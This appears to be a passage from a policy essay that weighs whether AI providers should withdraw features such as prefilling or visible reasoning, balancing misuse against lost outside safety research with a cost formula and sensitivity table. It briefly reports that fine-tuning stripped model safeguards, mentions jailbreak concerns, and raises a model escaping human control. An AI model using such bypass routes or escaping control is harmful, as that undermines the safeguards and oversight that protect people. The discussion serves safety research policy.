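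In response to the worry about leaks, the same commenter argued that as AI companies grow, they will want systems that stay secure even if an employee is hostile. Once a company has built a fine-tuning service that it can safely offer to thousands of employees, extending it to a fifth as many outsiders shouldn't add much risk. This is plausible for large companies, but it depends on security work that they may not finish for years.

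The post's author did not expect safeguards to be a major obstacle and had not seen outside researchers complain about them. Some commenters then reported problems. One researcher said that cyber safeguards had recently been a "huge issue" for experiments on controlling untrustworthy AI. A METR employee wrote that if METR were permanently subject to Fable's safeguards, it would be much less able to measure how well models do AI research. Another commenter said that Apollo Research could not use Fable without the classifiers for AI development. Verified-access schemes existed for cybersecurity, but one participant knew of none for AI research and development.

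A provider could also limit how much each user sees instead of who has access. In Hubinger's thread, someone proposed letting each user read one full chain of thought a day. People rarely have time to read many, and they could save the daily view for a suspicious answer. But someone with 10,000 fake accounts could collect 10,000 chains a day, so the limit would work only if the provider also checked identities.

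### Safety reasons and commercial ones

Some restrictions have a stated safety reason, some have a commercial one, and distillation involves both. Sanders said OpenAI disabled prefilling for safety reasons. But when someone asked him for a different API option, his main worry was that dozens of small additions would confuse developers.

Distillation was part of a wider dispute over open models in the summer of 2026. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic did not sign an open letter supporting open models and published its own position three days later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than the US and that models could help with cyberattacks and biological attacks. He called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

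If the company copying the model were a careful domestic competitor with good safeguards, the safety argument would mostly disappear, but Anthropic would still lose sales. A provider that would block that competitor just as firmly has reasons that are at least partly commercial. Commercial reasons weaken the claim that researchers should give up access for the sake of public safety, though they don't make the restriction wrong, since a company may protect its work.

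Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* alleges that many companies limit what their models can do to prevent researchers from finding safety problems. Restrictions can have that effect, but each of the disputed features has other plausible reasons for its removal.

### Weighing harm prevented against findings lost

The total number of attacks that use a feature is the wrong measure of what its withdrawal prevents. Other safeguards would have stopped some of them, and some attackers will get the same result another way. Likewise, not every study that used the feature is lost. The comparison should be between what changes on each side:

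harm prevented = A × (1 − f) × (1 − s)

harm from lost findings = N × (1 − r) × u × v

In the first line, A is the number of seriously harmful answers that attackers would get through the feature in a year with no other safeguards, f is the share that other safeguards stop, and s is the share of the rest that attackers would get by other means. In the second line, N is the number of research findings that use the feature, r is the share researchers could still make without it, u is the share the company acts on, and v is the number of harmful answers that each resulting fix prevents.

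In an invented example, attackers using a feature would get 1,000 harmful answers if there were no filters. Filters stop 95% of these, and attackers could get 80% of the remaining 50 by other means, so withdrawing the feature would prevent 10 harmful answers. Researchers make 20 findings a year with the feature and could make 12 of them without it. The company would have acted on a quarter of the 8 lost findings, and each fix would have prevented 8 harmful answers, so losing the research would allow 16. On these figures the company should keep the feature, though small changes to them would reverse the decision.

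| Estimate changed | Harm prevented | Harm from lost findings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 16 | Keep |
| Filters stop 90%, not 95% | 20 | 16 | Withdraw |
| Attackers can replace 60%, not 80% | 20 | 16 | Withdraw |
| Researchers can replace 80%, not 60% | 10 | 8 | Withdraw |
| Company acts on 10% of findings, not 25% | 10 | 6.4 | Withdraw |

The decision depends most on how many attacks the filters stop. If they stop 92%, keeping the feature and withdrawing it are equally good, and if they stop fewer, withdrawal is better. Anthropic's short reply mattered so much in the LessWrong exchange because, if the classifiers were robust to prefilling, removing it would achieve very little on the subjects they cover.

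The evidence for the classifiers has improved since then. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a version that runs a low-compute check on Claude's internal activations for all traffic, then sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. It uses about 1% more compute and refuses far fewer harmless requests than the original. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Yet Anthropic withdrew prefilling a few weeks after announcing this version, and described the feature in its Opus 4.6 system card as a significant route to misuse. The classifiers focus mainly on subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, so they could be effective and prefilling still a significant risk if most of that misuse was on other subjects.

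Restricted access can be better than either leaving the feature open or withdrawing it from everyone, depending on how many researchers it reaches. Suppose the company withdraws the feature from the public, but a programme for vetted researchers restores 6 of the 8 lost findings, and abuse of the programme brings back 1 of the 10 harmful answers. The restriction then prevents 9 harmful answers, and the 2 findings still lost count as much as 4 harmful answers, so restricting access is better than leaving the feature open. If the programme restored only 3 findings, the 5 still lost would count as much as 10 harmful answers, and leaving the feature open would be better. A programme that pays for ordinary API use restores none of the lost findings.

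(The sums leave out customers who use the feature for ordinary work, and they put every kind of harm in the same unit. The commenter who opposed Sanders would probably object to the second simplification. If one finding in a hundred helped to stop a future model from escaping human control, the average value of a fix could be far higher than 8 harmful answers, and almost no estimate of ordinary misuse would justify losing it.)

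### Whether attackers can simply switch

Attackers have many alternatives to prefilling, such as rewording requests, running an open-weight model or fine-tuning. *Illusory Safety*, published by FAR.AI in 2025, reports that fine-tuning removed DeepSeek-R1's safeguards without spoiling the quality of its answers. It also reports that the safeguards were easy to remove from the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune.

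Researchers usually find it harder than attackers to switch models. Someone who wants instructions for a crime can use any model that will write them, but finding out whether Claude conceals its aims requires studying Claude. A restriction can therefore hinder researchers more than attackers, even though both lose the same feature.

The best reply is that the alternatives are worse in the cases that matter most. An open-weight model can't replace a closed one for a task that only the strongest closed models can do, and an attacker who has to use a less reliable method may give up or make more mistakes that filters can catch. Distillers have even less choice, because a weaker model's reasoning is less useful to them than the reasoning they wanted to copy. Attackers' ability to switch is therefore a good argument against removing prefilling to prevent ordinary misuse, but a much weaker one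 against hiding a leading model's reasoning.

Sanders hoped that providers would act jointly, which would address part of the problem. Elsewhere in the thread, he warned that if nine of ten providers had strong controls on malicious customers and one didn't, people would build harmful AI with the tenth. The same reasoning suggests that a company gains little by removing prefilling if other providers keep it. Even if providers removed it together, people could still prefill open-weight models.

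### Whether outside findings change what companies do

Obstructing outside research does little harm to safety unless companies act on that research, and they clearly act on some of it. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues extracted part of a model, and Anthropic made the hidden safeguard in Fable 5 visible after what Willison called a "huge outcry". But the API changes took options away from researchers, and Anthropic's change followed from reading a system card, which requires no API feature. Neither case shows that companies often fix a model's behaviour because of experiments like those that used prefilling.

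However, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 after Apollo Research had concluded that it couldn't give a formal assessment in the time available. Evaluators may also hold back from pressuring companies. In the discussion of *Model access for third-parties*, the METR employee said that METR was not very adversarial towards AI companies day to day and had options it didn't use. One participant thought evaluators had good reason not to reveal special access, since other groups would then pester the companies for it too. Another replied that a company can easily refuse such requests, and that safety groups who kept quiet to spare it the trouble were working against their own interests.

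The strongest defence of outside research is that it can be useful even when companies ignore it. A published finding can also reach customers choosing between models, regulators who can demand changes, and other developers whose models may have the same fault. The u in the formula should then include everyone who might act on the finding. This makes findings more valuable than company responses alone would suggest, but their value is also harder to estimate, since a regulator may take years to act.

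### Whether a company can wait for signs of harm

If a company can remove a feature as soon as harm appears, it has less reason to remove it in advance. Removing a feature from a hosted model is easy, as Anthropic showed when it abruptly withdrew prefilling. Whole models can also go offline, as Fable did soon after its June release amid US government concerns about jailbreaks. Willison wrote at the time that he wasn't optimistic about it returning soon. Developers of open-weight models can't withdraw features or models this way because they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

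But switching off a feature doesn't undo what people did with it, and one successful biological attack could do more damage than years of research would prevent. The company may not notice the harm, since attackers don't report their successes and a dangerous answer can look like a legitimate one in the logs. Waiting makes most sense where the likely harm is small, visible and spread over many incidents, so that the company can react before much of it has happened.

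Removing features early can also do irreversible harm. If researchers can't examine a model before its provider retires it, they may never learn what they would have found, including how an unwanted behaviour began. *Model access for third-parties* also warns that precedents on access may be hard to reverse. A company could reduce both problems by setting an end date for a restriction and publishing the evidence it would need to renew the restriction. Sanders and his critics could then argue about measured rates of misuse, which neither side had in 2025.
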